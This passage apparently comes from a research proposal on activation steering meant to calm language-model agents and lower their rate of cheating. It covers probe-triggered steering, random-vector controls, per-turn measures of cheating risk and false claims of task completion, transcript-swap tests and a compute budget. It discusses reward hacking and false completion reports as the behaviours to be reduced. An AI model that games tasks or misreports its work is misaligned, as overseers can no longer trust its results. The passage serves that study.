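The instruction belongs there because reassuring prompts lowered Gemma's average frustration from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations, although 10.5% of replies remained highly frustrated.

For steering on demand, the Qwen results favour a trigger based on a rise over one based on a fixed level. If rₜ is the average task badness reading over turn *t*, the program would steer at turn *t* when

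mean(rₜ₋₃, …, rₜ₋₁) − mean(rₜ₋₂₀, …, rₜ₋₁₀) > δ

with the threshold δ chosen on separate runs. The probe should read the residual stream just before steering changes it. Otherwise, subtracting task badness would lower the reading, switch the steering off and let the pressure return.

The random vectors matter because most of the effect may come from the trigger rather than from the specific vector. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tests a triggered method on agents that ask unnecessary questions. In a Qwen model, two control vectors had no effect under the same trigger. But in a Gemma model, a vector for writing style reduced an overseer's interventions by 89%, compared with 63% for the intended vector. The condition with random moments follows *VERS* (2026), which uses a probe to determine when to suspend steering. Its control suspends steering in blocks of the same length that start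 at random.

Steering at one layer may be too weak. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's activations from falling below a set minimum along the direction associated with its usual assistant character. The method had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once.

Researchers should measure more than whether the agent cheats. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), which sets out a comparison of constant and triggered steering against cheating, also counts successful tasks and false claims of completion. For calming, researchers should add the risk of cheating at each turn and how long the agent works honestly on hard solvable tasks. If steering lowers the risk as much at turn 150 as at turn 15, and the agent works honestly for as long as it does without steering, the effect has lasted. If steering shortens the runs but leaves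 the risk at each turn unchanged, the agent is only stopping sooner.

Researchers could swap transcripts mid-run to test whether the effect comes from continued steering or from the calm text already in the transcript. At turn 100, they could give a steered run's transcript to an unsteered copy of the model, and an unsteered run's transcript to a steered copy. If the unsteered copy continued as safely as the steered agent would have, the calm text would be enough to maintain the effect by then, and steering could stop. If its risk jumped back to the unsteered level, the agent would need steering throughout.

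The experiment would take a manageable amount of compute. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 2% to 1% per turn requires about 65 first violations across the two conditions. That means about 63 runs per condition if each run lasts 50 turns, or about 235 if each lasts 10. At three GPU-hours per run, seven conditions of 63 runs would take roughly 1,300 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to test enough random vectors.
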